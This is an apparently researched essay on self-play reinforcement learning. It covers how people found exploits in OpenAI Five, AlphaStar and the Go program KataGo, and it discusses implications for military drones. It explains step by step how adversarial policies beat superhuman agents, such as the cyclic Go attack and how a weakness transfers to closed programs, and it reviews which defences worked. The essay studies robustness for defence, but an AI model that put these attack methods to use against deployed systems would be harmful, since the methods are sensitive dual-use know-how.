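Another approach changes the learning rule so that self-play stops cycling through the same strategies, and it uses no exploiters. DeepMind used it for DeepNash, a program that plays the board wargame Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different strengths and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that training against past versions is a helpful trick that lacks theoretical foundations and is hard to tune.

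DeepNash compares each player's policy π with a reference policy π_ref and changes the reward for an action a, answered by the opponent's action b, to

r′ = r − η · log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ) + η · log( π_opp(b) / π_ref,opp(b) )

A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than its reference policy does, and gains reward when the opponent does the same. The game remains zero-sum because each player's penalty is the other's bonus. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner moving towards paper pays an increasing penalty and stops before it plays paper every time, which gives the opponent less reason to switch to scissors. The players' policies therefore settle into an equilibrium of the altered game. This is not yet an equilibrium of the real game, so the settled policies become the new reference policies and the process repeats. In simple games, the sequence provably converges to a true equilibrium.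 DeepNash approximates the process with a neural network, and checking the result by calculating a best response is not feasible in Stratego.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, and reached third place in its rankings. These results were weaker evidence of its skill than they seemed, because most strong players had already left the site and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). In a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

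Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos, which also uses self-play without a league. Its training starts with a heavy penalty on predictable play and large policy updates, then gradually reduces both. When the penalty faded too quickly, the policy improved fast but then stopped learning and was often easy to exploit. Training took 163 million games and cost less than $8,000 in computing at 2025 prices, compared with 5.5 billion games and an estimated $3–4.5 million for DeepNash.

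Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to him and earned extra money for each win or draw, so he had time and a reason to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship. These are better tests of robustness than anonymous online games, but 20 games are far fewer than the millions that a trained attacker would play.

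Ataraxos could also overfit to itself. Before each move, it estimates the opponent's hidden pieces and plays out continuations, using its own network for both sides. This search raised its Elo from 2095 to 2218, but only because a penalty kept the chosen moves close to what the network had learned. Without the penalty, its Elo fell to 1733. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search had exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share.

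In June 2026, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reported that an agent trained by plain self-play, and rewarded only for winning, beat the best human players after seven days of training on four graphics processors. Superhuman strength therefore does not require a league, even in a strategy game with hidden information. It is harder to establish whether a league makes a policy less exploitable than regularised self-play does. Rudolph and colleagues' exact measurements covered only small games and did not include a league with AlphaStar's exploiters or its initial training on human games.

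## What weaknesses did opponents find in OpenAI Five and AlphaStar?

OpenAI trained its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, without a league, so no agent was trained specifically to find its weaknesses. In April 2019 the company invited the public to look for them. DeepMind also tested AlphaStar against people, first two professionals and then players online.

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five players, each controlling one character, called a hero. Three paths, called lanes, connect the teams' bases in opposite corners of the map. Weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march down every lane towards the enemy base, past a series of defensive towers. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the other team's base. Each team sees only what is near its own units and buildings.

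### The one-against-one bot

OpenAI began with a simpler form of the game, with one hero on each side. According to OpenAI (2018), the first version, in March 2017, beat other bots but got confused against people. The developers then randomised the health, speed and starting level of units during training. Playing against a copy that was faster or tougher than usual put the bot in situations that ordinary self-play would seldom produce, and with this change it began beating people. Later, a test player found a way to beat it consistently. He started to lose after the developers widened the randomisation, so the extra variety evidently prepared the bot for whatever he had been doing.

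In August 2017, during the week of The International, Dota 2's biggest tournament, a professional player called Pajkatt beat OpenAI's bot by buying a healing item, the magic wand, unusually early. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) explains that the bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight but had never played anyone with an early wand. Pajkatt lured it into a fight it expected to win, then healed. OpenAI added his item choices to the training games.

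Two days later, a new version beat Arteezy, one of the best players in the world, 10–0. Another professional, Sumail, then won two of his three games against that same version, although he lost all six against the next day's update and called it unbeatable. OpenAI also set up the bot at the tournament for anyone to attack "by any means possible". In more than 1,000 games, players found three kinds of winning exploit:

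- They led newly arrived enemy creeps on a chase around the map. Dozens of creeps ended up following the player instead of fighting, and the bot's tower eventually fell.
- They bought two cheap items that made them faster than the bot at the start, killed it early, and used the lead to kill it again.
- They hit it with three to five well-aimed spells in quick succession at the very start, which took considerable skill.

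Opponents found all three of these exploits, but self-play had also produced another. One version of the bot gave up a lot of health in the opening to tempt copies of itself into attacking recklessly. OpenAI temporarily replaced that opening with an older version's, and the bot learned to counter the bait through further self-play.

### How OpenAI Five trained

The five-player program kept the randomisation and added practice against its past versions, which made up 20% of its training games. The other 80% were against its latest version. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) explains that this practice was meant to prevent "strategy collapse", its term for the forgetting described in the previous section.

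Each past version i has a score qᵢ, and the training system picks it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. When the current agent beats that version, the score changes to

qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N · pᵢ)

where N is the number of past versions. A loss leaves the score alone. Versions that the agent beats easily therefore fade from the schedule, much as they do in AlphaStar's league. But every opponent still comes from the same training run.

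To make up for some of this, the developers randomised the heroes' starting strength, speed and gold, their equipment, and each team's five heroes in training games. The agents also tended to move down a single lane as a group of five and fight whoever they met, so the developers assigned heroes to random lanes and penalised them for leaving. A later experiment on early training showed little benefit from this.

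OpenAI Five lost both of its matches against professionals at The International in August 2018. It lost the first to "high-level strategic pushes", according to OpenAI's *The International 2018 results* (2018). The April 2019 version, after eight times as much training, won 99.9% of its games against the version that lost in 2018. On 13 April it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

### The public trial

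Five days later, OpenAI opened the program to anyone who registered, in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it knew its one-against-one bot was exploitable and wanted to find out how exploitable OpenAI Five was. Before the event began, Irpan (2019) fully expected somebody to find a "cheese strategy", players' slang for a gimmicky trick, that the program handled badly.

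The Arena ran for a little over three days. Berner and colleagues report that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games, and that 29 of those teams won a total of 42. OpenAI Five therefore lost 0.6% of its games. However, its 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes before play started because the team disliked its selection of heroes. Excluding these games raises the loss rate to 1.0% (42 losses and 4,075 wins). That rate probably slightly overstates how often people could win, because most teams that quit midway were presumably losing.

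Humans first beat OpenAI Five after 459 games and just over six hours, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the site that the Dota community had "teamed up, cataloging every weakness", but that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. His claim about easy exploits seems fair, since one that any casual player could copy would probably have spread within hours and produced far more than 42 wins.

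### The team that won ten times

A few teams did much better than the rest. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) and GamesBeat both report that a single team won ten games. If so, the other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, and at least 24 of them won exactly once. (The press counts of teams with two or three wins in a row do not quite fit these totals.)

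ONE Esports, a trade news site, describes the ten wins as a streak. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since even a team that wins half its games would win all of a given ten only about once in a thousand tries. The team had probably found something that worked nearly every time.

According to the site, the human players used split-pushing. They spread out and attacked buildings in undefended lanes, then left to attack somewhere else when OpenAI Five's heroes arrived. This let them avoid large group fights, where OpenAI Five was strong.

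The human team also had to survive while OpenAI Five's heroes attacked its base. Buildings in Dota 2 take much less damage when the attackers have no creeps nearby, a rule known as backdoor protection. The players therefore intercepted the enemy creeps before they reached the base, so OpenAI Five's heroes arrived without them and could not break through. Meanwhile, the players used invisibility to escape ambushes and attack buildings, and they bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once OpenAI Five's Ancient was exposed, they destroyed it quickly because OpenAI Five was slow to return and defend it.

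ONE Esports does not name a source for this account, and the other reports of the ten wins do not describe the tactic. But the account fits what others knew about the program. In a Reddit thread that gwern started about the OG match, a commenter had already called split-pushing the typical counter to the bots' grouped attacks. Answering questions on Reddit during the Arena, a team member posting as nadipity explained that a script, not the learned policy, decided when to buy consumable items such as wards. Players place wards around the map to see hidden areas, and one type reveals invisible enemies. Another team member wrote that the program's use of wards was "way worse than expected", which may partly explain why invisibility worked so well.

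Brockman wrote that the scripted parts "are a clear weakness that won't change with training", but that the program could still learn to deal with invisibility. More self-play might have taught it to do so, but only if invisible raids on buildings came up often enough in training. An agent that prefers group fights may rarely encounter such raids when it practises against copies that share this preference.

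Split-pushing was probably harder in the Arena than it would be in the full game. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the Reddit commenter pointed out that the heroes best suited to split-pushing were not among them. Opponents couldn't use those heroes either, so the Arena results may understate how exploitable the program would have been with all 117.

### Why a 99.4% win rate can hide this

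OpenAI switched off learning during the Arena, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. Every team faced the same fixed policy, so a tactic that worked once was likely to work again. The Arena resembled the exploitability tests described earlier, with people as the attackers, but most of them had little time to learn, since the average team played 2.3 games.

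Suppose that one team in a thousand knows a tactic that beats the program 90% of the time, and that all the others win 0.5% of their games. If every team plays equally often, the program wins

0.999 × 99.5% + 0.001 × 10% ≈ 99.4%

of its games, the same as in the Arena. If half the teams learn the tactic, the win rate drops to about 55%, and if all of them do, it drops to 10%. The policy is identical in all three cases, so the first figure mostly reflects how few opponents know the tactic.

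One team's ten wins lowered OpenAI Five's overall win rate in the Arena by about 0.14 percentage points. GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. That figure overstates how good those teams were, because it leaves out teams that never won, but it suggests that OpenAI Five's results varied a great deal between opponents.

The average would matter even less for a weapon. An enemy that found a reliable tactic against one drone could use it against every drone running the same policy, and would have no reason to return to losing tactics.

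### AlphaStar's loss to MaNa

In December 2018, AlphaStar played two professional StarCraft II players in private. It beat TLO 5–0 when he was not playing his usual race, and then beat MaNa, a higher-ranked player who was playing his usual race, 5–0. Each of the ten games was against a different agent, so neither player could learn an opponent's habits in one game and exploit them in the next. Fortune (2019) quotes TLO on how difficult it is to play an opponent so unlike a human without previous experience of it.

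DeepMind revealed these results on 24 January 2019 and broadcast one more game, which MaNa won. In The Escapist's account of how he won, AlphaStar's army was marching towards his base when he flew two units into AlphaStar's base. They could do some damage but were no serious threat, and AlphaStar could have ignored them and attacked. Instead, it turned the whole army round. When the army got home, MaNa flew his units away. When it set out again, he brought them back, and the army turned round again.

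Human players call this harassment and usually counter it by leaving a few suitable defenders at home. AlphaStar instead kept walking its army back and forth while MaNa built up his own. His scouting had shown that AlphaStar was relying on large numbers of one unit, the Stalker, so he made Immortals, which beat Stalkers, as the StarCraft site TL.net reported in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019). A commenter on the same page wrote that AlphaStar had answered the raids "perfectly consistently, which was exactly the problem". Once MaNa had seen the response, he could trigger it whenever he needed time.

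OpenAI Five apparently had the opposite fault of being too slow to defend its base. In both cases, though, the opponent won by forcing the program to choose between attacking and defending, which it repeatedly did badly.

One game is not much evidence, and the conditions had changed. The earlier agents could see everything visible on the map at once, but the agent in the live game had to move a camera, as people do. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* attributes the loss to a "blatant failure of the AI to manage its units sensibly", and the camera may have contributed to that failure. It is also unclear whether the same tactic would have worked against any of the ten earlier agents, because MaNa had not tried it on them in a comparable way.

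### The ladder games

DeepMind then tested a later version of AlphaStar on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service, which matches players of similar rating. This version used the camera and had limits on how fast it could act. Its final ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, which placed it above 99.8% of ranked players.

The final version of AlphaStar played only 30 games with each race, starting from the rating of a version saved earlier in training. If one opponent in a thousand had known a reliable counter, the chance of meeting one in 90 games would have been about 9%. That opponent would usually have beaten AlphaStar only once, and the loss would have looked no different from its other losses.

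Vinyals and colleagues designed these anonymous games to estimate AlphaStar's strength under roughly stable conditions, not to measure how exploitable it is under repeated play. These aims conflict because a rating is easiest to interpret when opponents do not adapt to the player being rated, while finding exploits depends on their adapting. MaNa's win is better evidence of exploitability than the 99.8% figure, even though it was only one game, because MaNa found a weakness and used it several times.

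OpenAI retired OpenAI Five as a competitor and did not repeat the Arena with a stronger program. The developers said on Reddit that they had no plans to keep it open to the public, partly because each update to Dota 2 would leave it further behind. They also trained a successor, Rerun, which won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. But OpenAI Five relied heavily on group battles, so those wins are little evidence of how Rerun would cope with a team that avoided them. Agents that other groups have built for these games would need their own trials, with opponents who know what they are facing and can play the same version many times. The automated attackers in the next section can play millions of such games, far more than the few that human volunteers can manage in an evening.

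## Why can weak adversaries beat superhuman Go programs?

The people who beat OpenAI Five and AlphaStar were good at those games, but an automated attacker may not need to be. An adversarial policy is trained only to beat one fixed victim, and some of these policies beat superhuman programs but lose to beginners.

### Blockers that lie down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated humanoids and ants that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. They froze each victim and trained an attacker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, rewarding the attacker only for winning. The attacker could observe the victim's actions but had no access to its network.

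In the game where a runner tries to get past a blocker, an ordinary blocker won 47% of the time and the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker dropped to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position. The runner, whose observation includes the positions of the blocker's joints, fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the team replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99% of races. Against the ordinary blocker, it lost 78% of races, up from 47% when it could see, so seeing the opponent helped in normal play and hurt only against the adversary. Blockers that went limp or moved at random won less than 1% of races, so odd behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner.

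The method worked less well in sumo, where a wrestler that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the adversary. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of its matches, less than ordinary opponents did. Four-legged ants were much harder to attack than humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because an ant has fewer joints that an attacker can position to mislead its opponent, though a four-legged body is also harder to topple.

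Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first had. It blocked the runner in a more sensible way, by lying on the ground and tripping it.

These humanoids were clumsier than people, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Go programs were a better test, because the best are far stronger than any human player.

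### Training an attacker against KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond 128 visits.

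The attacker had what the researchers call gray-box access to a frozen copy of KataGo, meaning it could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output but could not read the network's weights. It began with a randomly initialized network and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. It also searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo so that it could win some games. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a later version or gave KataGo more search.

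The first successful attacker needed 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Like Timbers and colleagues' attacker, it won because its opponent passed too early and the scoring software left the attacker's dead stones on the board. KataGo had trained under variants of these scoring rules and the team had set it to use them, so the win is an opponent exploit in computer Go. If the software is meant to represent Go as people play it, the win depends on a scoring flaw and is also a simulator exploit.

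Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 of its test games against this patched version. They trained a new attacker against the patched version, and it found the cyclic attack, which wins by capturing stones and also works under human rules. It worked just as well against the original KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
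|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker used only 600 visits. Training it took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, or about 14% of the computing that Wang and colleagues estimated was used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later revised the share to 10%.

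### How the cyclic attack works

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group. A player captures one of the opponent's groups by occupying every empty point next to it, and then takes it off the board. Players therefore have to track how many empty points each group has left.

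The attacker places a few stones where they look doomed. KataGo surrounds them, and its stones join up into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside, so that it has enemy stones on both sides and is running out of adjacent empty points. KataGo could still save the ring easily, for example by capturing the few stones inside, but it plays elsewhere. Eventually the attacker fills the last empty point and captures the ring, which is usually big enough to decide the game.

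In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move, because the attacker had opened so badly. The attacker began the small inner group at move 20 and started closing in at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a person with only a few months' experience might have found. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before, so a person relying on that estimate to supervise the program would get almost no warning.

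David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network evaluates a group by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, the information returns to where it started, so the network may count the same empty points repeatedly and rate the group as safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for this by comparing pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The change barely affected the actual state of the game, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

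Rings are rare in ordinary games, and self-play is unlikely to correct the mistake. If both copies of the program evaluate a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it, so the copy that has the ring seldom loses because of it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals practised and analysed games with it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

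Search helps only partly, because it relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had just made a losing move against an earlier version of the attacker. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The final attacker, trained against much deeper search, set longer traps. Against KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move.

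### A loop from beginners to superhuman play

The attacker is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it both as black and as white. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was at some disadvantage there because its search predicted people's moves using KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much.

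The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. This loop includes both a novice and a superhuman program, whereas in the idealised layered games that Czarnecki and colleagues analysed, loops form only among strategies of similar strength. Judging by an Elo rating based on its games with people, the attacker should almost never beat KataGo.

### Transfer to other programs and to people

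Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. The attacker was also still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so it must have mispredicted many of them.

People could use the attack much more reliably. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then used the attack himself without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo that was the strongest program on the KGS Go server at the time. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a professional beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they were searching with 100,000 visits per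 move. Other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's program FineArt with the same idea.

The trained attacker was closely fitted to one version of KataGo. After the team retrained it against a newer version, its win rate against the old one fell from 97% to 56%. Pelrine had learned the general plan and could adapt the details to each opponent. The plan is to build an inner group, get the opponent to surround it, and then surround the surrounding stones.

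### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers began training it against cyclic attacks in December 2022. They started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which such an attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 test games against a version that used search. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against that version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings of stones.

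Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two other defences. In the first, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If Wu's explanation is right, a transformer might not make the same mistake.

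The table shows how new or retrained attackers did. The last column compares the computing used to train the attacker, and any earlier attackers it was built on, with the computing used to train the victim.

| Defended program | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
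| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, unlike the others, KataGo gives away two stones where it would normally capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids. More search makes this attack much less effective.

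In Go, developing a new attack can take little compute once an earlier one exists. Tseng and colleagues' totals imply that adapting a 2023 attacker to the May 2024 version took about 290 days on one graphics processor, less than 1% of the compute used to train that version.

After the nine rounds, the final version usually beat all the earlier attackers, and the separately trained attacker's win rate against it fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. But the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, using a slightly different ring. The defence also weakened the program, which lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo it had started from when both used equal search. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, which limited the number of rounds.

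The 467% figure for the transformer is high because the transformer had trained for only 563 processor-days and most of the attacker's computing had gone into beating the original KataGo. Retraining the attacker for the transformer took about 410 processor-days. The transformer was also weaker than KataGo, and reached top human level only with about 32,000 visits. Still, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against it without retraining, although the transformer had learned entirely from its own self-play. The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause.

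Amateurs can defend against all these attacks almost every time, and the differences between rings hardly matter to them. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general principle. The same team notes that other researchers tested a hybrid of the two network types on a set of cyclic positions and found it more robust but still vulnerable. Both Go teams suggest trying response oracles or DeepNash's regularised self-play, but tested neither. The results for KataGo's own training stop at May 2024, and later versions may be harder to beat.

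### Does an attacker need a copy of the victim?

An obvious reply is that these attackers had advantages that an enemy would lack. The cyclic attacker played about a million training games against KataGo and consulted its network throughout. KataGo's developers publish every version of the program, which an armed force would not do with a weapon. (A later section discusses captured and copied weapons.)

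The victim's policy also stayed fixed during each stage of training, which is fairly realistic for a weapon. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a policy and then freeze it, because further learning could introduce new faults. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while attackers are still learning to beat it, but a weapon updated this way would no longer be exactly the one its owner had tested.

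A stronger objection, at least for automated attacks, is that the attacker needs a copy of the target to train against. An attacker trained on KataGo lost more than 93% of its games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. An enemy who trained a policy against the wrong drone could expect similarly poor results.

Keeping a program secret protects it less against someone who understands why an attack works. Pelrine did not need a million games against each program he beat, and FineArt lost to the cyclic attack although Tencent had not released FineArt's code. Wang and colleagues warn that attackers could find a weakness in an open program and then use it against a closed one. Similarly, a state could attack its own drones in simulation, work out why some attacks succeed, and try the same ideas on an enemy's drones. A failed attempt would have much worse consequences than a lost game of Go, but the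 state might not need many attempts.

How often this would work is uncertain, because transfer is unusually easy in Go. All the programs play the same game on the same board, and most learned by similar methods. Rival drones would probably have different sensors, airframes and simulators, so a weakness in one might not exist in the other. The risk is greater if both sides train by the same published self-play methods, because the transformer's losses suggest that programs can acquire the same weakness without sharing a network design or training games.

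## Can an observer read intent from strategies learned in self-play?

A state that meets a rival's drone may have to judge what the rival sent it to do before deciding whether to fight it. Intent here means the operators' orders and what the drone will do next under them, since the policy itself may have no intentions. Observers usually judge intent from how an aircraft moves, because pilots with similar training and orders tend to fly alike. A policy learned in self-play may have been trained without any examples of human flying, so its movements may not fit the patterns observers know.

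### What makes the play look alien?

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world Go champion. Its 37th move in the second game was exceptionally strong and surprised both Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, so it could estimate how likely a person was to play a given move. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, its estimate for this move was 1 in 10,000.

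AlphaZero learned chess without any human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a position in which it moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away. The bishop then retreats to a square it could have reached in one move, which is where a grandmaster put it. Someone watching only the bishop would see a wasted move, because the reason for the detour appears four moves later. In one continuation that AlphaZero calculated, White gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six. The sacrifice works because the pawn that chased the bishop has weakened the protection around Black's king. If that pawn had not moved, White would be losing.

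*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a longer preprint by the same team, suggests some reasons for the difference. People learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, which limit the plans they consider. They also choose moves that are awkward for another person, while AlphaZero, having trained against itself, plays as if the opponent will find the best reply. And because nothing in its training rewarded a quick win, AlphaZero sometimes takes a slow route where a grandmaster would simplify and finish the game. If this is right, slow play by such a policy does not indicate hesitation. However, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts represented in AlphaZero's network, so its play is not entirely foreign.

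Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five also attacked with heroes who were low on health, moved heroes around the map much more often than people do, and readily spent resources and abilities that take a long time to recharge. When a human player uses such an ability, they probably think the fight is important, and when they move a hero out of its usual area, they may be about to attack somewhere else. OpenAI Five did both routinely, so an opponent could conclude less from them. Berner and colleagues caution that its style is hard to analyse rigorously and was probably influenced by the extra rewards they had designed, such as those for collecting resources. Some of the habits may therefore reflect how the designers scored the game more than anything the program discovered about it.

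Other strange behaviour is a mistake. KataGo ignored groups of stones that a beginner would have saved, and AlphaStar marched its army back and forth while MaNa built up his own. Afterwards, analysts can usually tell a mistake from a good but unfamiliar idea by checking whether it keeps working against other strong opponents and whether people who copy it do better. During a crisis there may be no time for these checks, and an observer could mistake a blunder for a deliberate trap, or a long-term plan for a malfunction.

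People have also misjudged where a strange move came from. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that Garry Kasparov was so surprised by the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997 that he accused IBM's team of cheating, a charge he maintained for nearly 20 years. Deep Blue relied on human chess knowledge and fast search, so people can misread even a machine built on familiar ideas.

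### Can people learn to understand it?

Schut and colleagues tested whether grandmasters could learn concepts extracted from AlphaZero's network. To find candidate concepts, they looked for patterns of activity in the network that distinguished lines of play AlphaZero preferred from lines it rejected. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped an earlier version of AlphaZero choose the right moves in new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not represent those concepts consistently better than human games did.

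Four leading grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first tried to solve puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new ones. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the calculations and 24 of 51 afterwards. The largest individual improvement was from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and the smallest was from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

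Scores went up on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and went down on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the published counts give at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. Even with the larger error, the gain would be unlikely to arise by chance, but its cause is less clear. The trial had no comparison group, the later puzzles may have been easier, and the first round may have taught the players to look for odd moves in general. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

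One grandmaster apparently failed to learn a concept that involved giving up material for space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected its move in a later one because Black could try to keep the extra material. In AlphaZero's evaluation, the rook defending that material would be badly placed. So a person can correctly predict a policy's move in one position without having learned what the policy prioritizes.

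Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. They compared each with the move KataGo would have chosen. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

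Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before the change, the first new move in a game scored an average of 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09, because new moves had improved much more than familiar ones.

Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of this. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among moves 21 to 50, by which point almost no game still follows a recorded sequence. But KataGo did the scoring, so a human habit that KataGo shares would count as good play even if it were a mistake.

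*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) found a smaller effect in 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024. The arrival of superhuman programs disrupted the distribution of opening moves only modestly and briefly. The two results are compatible, because players can open in much the same way and still play the next 50 moves differently.

Access to the programs seems to have been important. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who could not use such a program, did not improve significantly, while peers who could use one did. The grandmasters likewise had AlphaZero's calculations to study. A state watching a rival's drone would have neither the policy nor its calculations, so it would be closer to the army players' position.

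### Why good play gives little away

An observer of chess or Go can see the whole board, so the difficulty lies in understanding the moves. In a game with hidden information, a strong policy may also have to conceal the player's private information. Suppose there is £100 in a pot, and one player holds a card that is equally likely to win or lose. She can bet £100 or give up the pot. If she bets, her opponent can fold or put in £100 of his own to see the card.

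If she bet only with winning cards, he would always fold and she would never earn more than the pot. If she always bet, he would always call. At equilibrium she bets with every winning card and half the losing ones, so two thirds of her bets are genuine. Calling then wins him £200 a third of the time and loses him £100 two thirds of the time, for an average of zero, the same as folding. Her bet raises his estimate that she has a winning card from 50% to 67%, but this doesn't help him choose between calling and folding, even if he knows her policy exactly.

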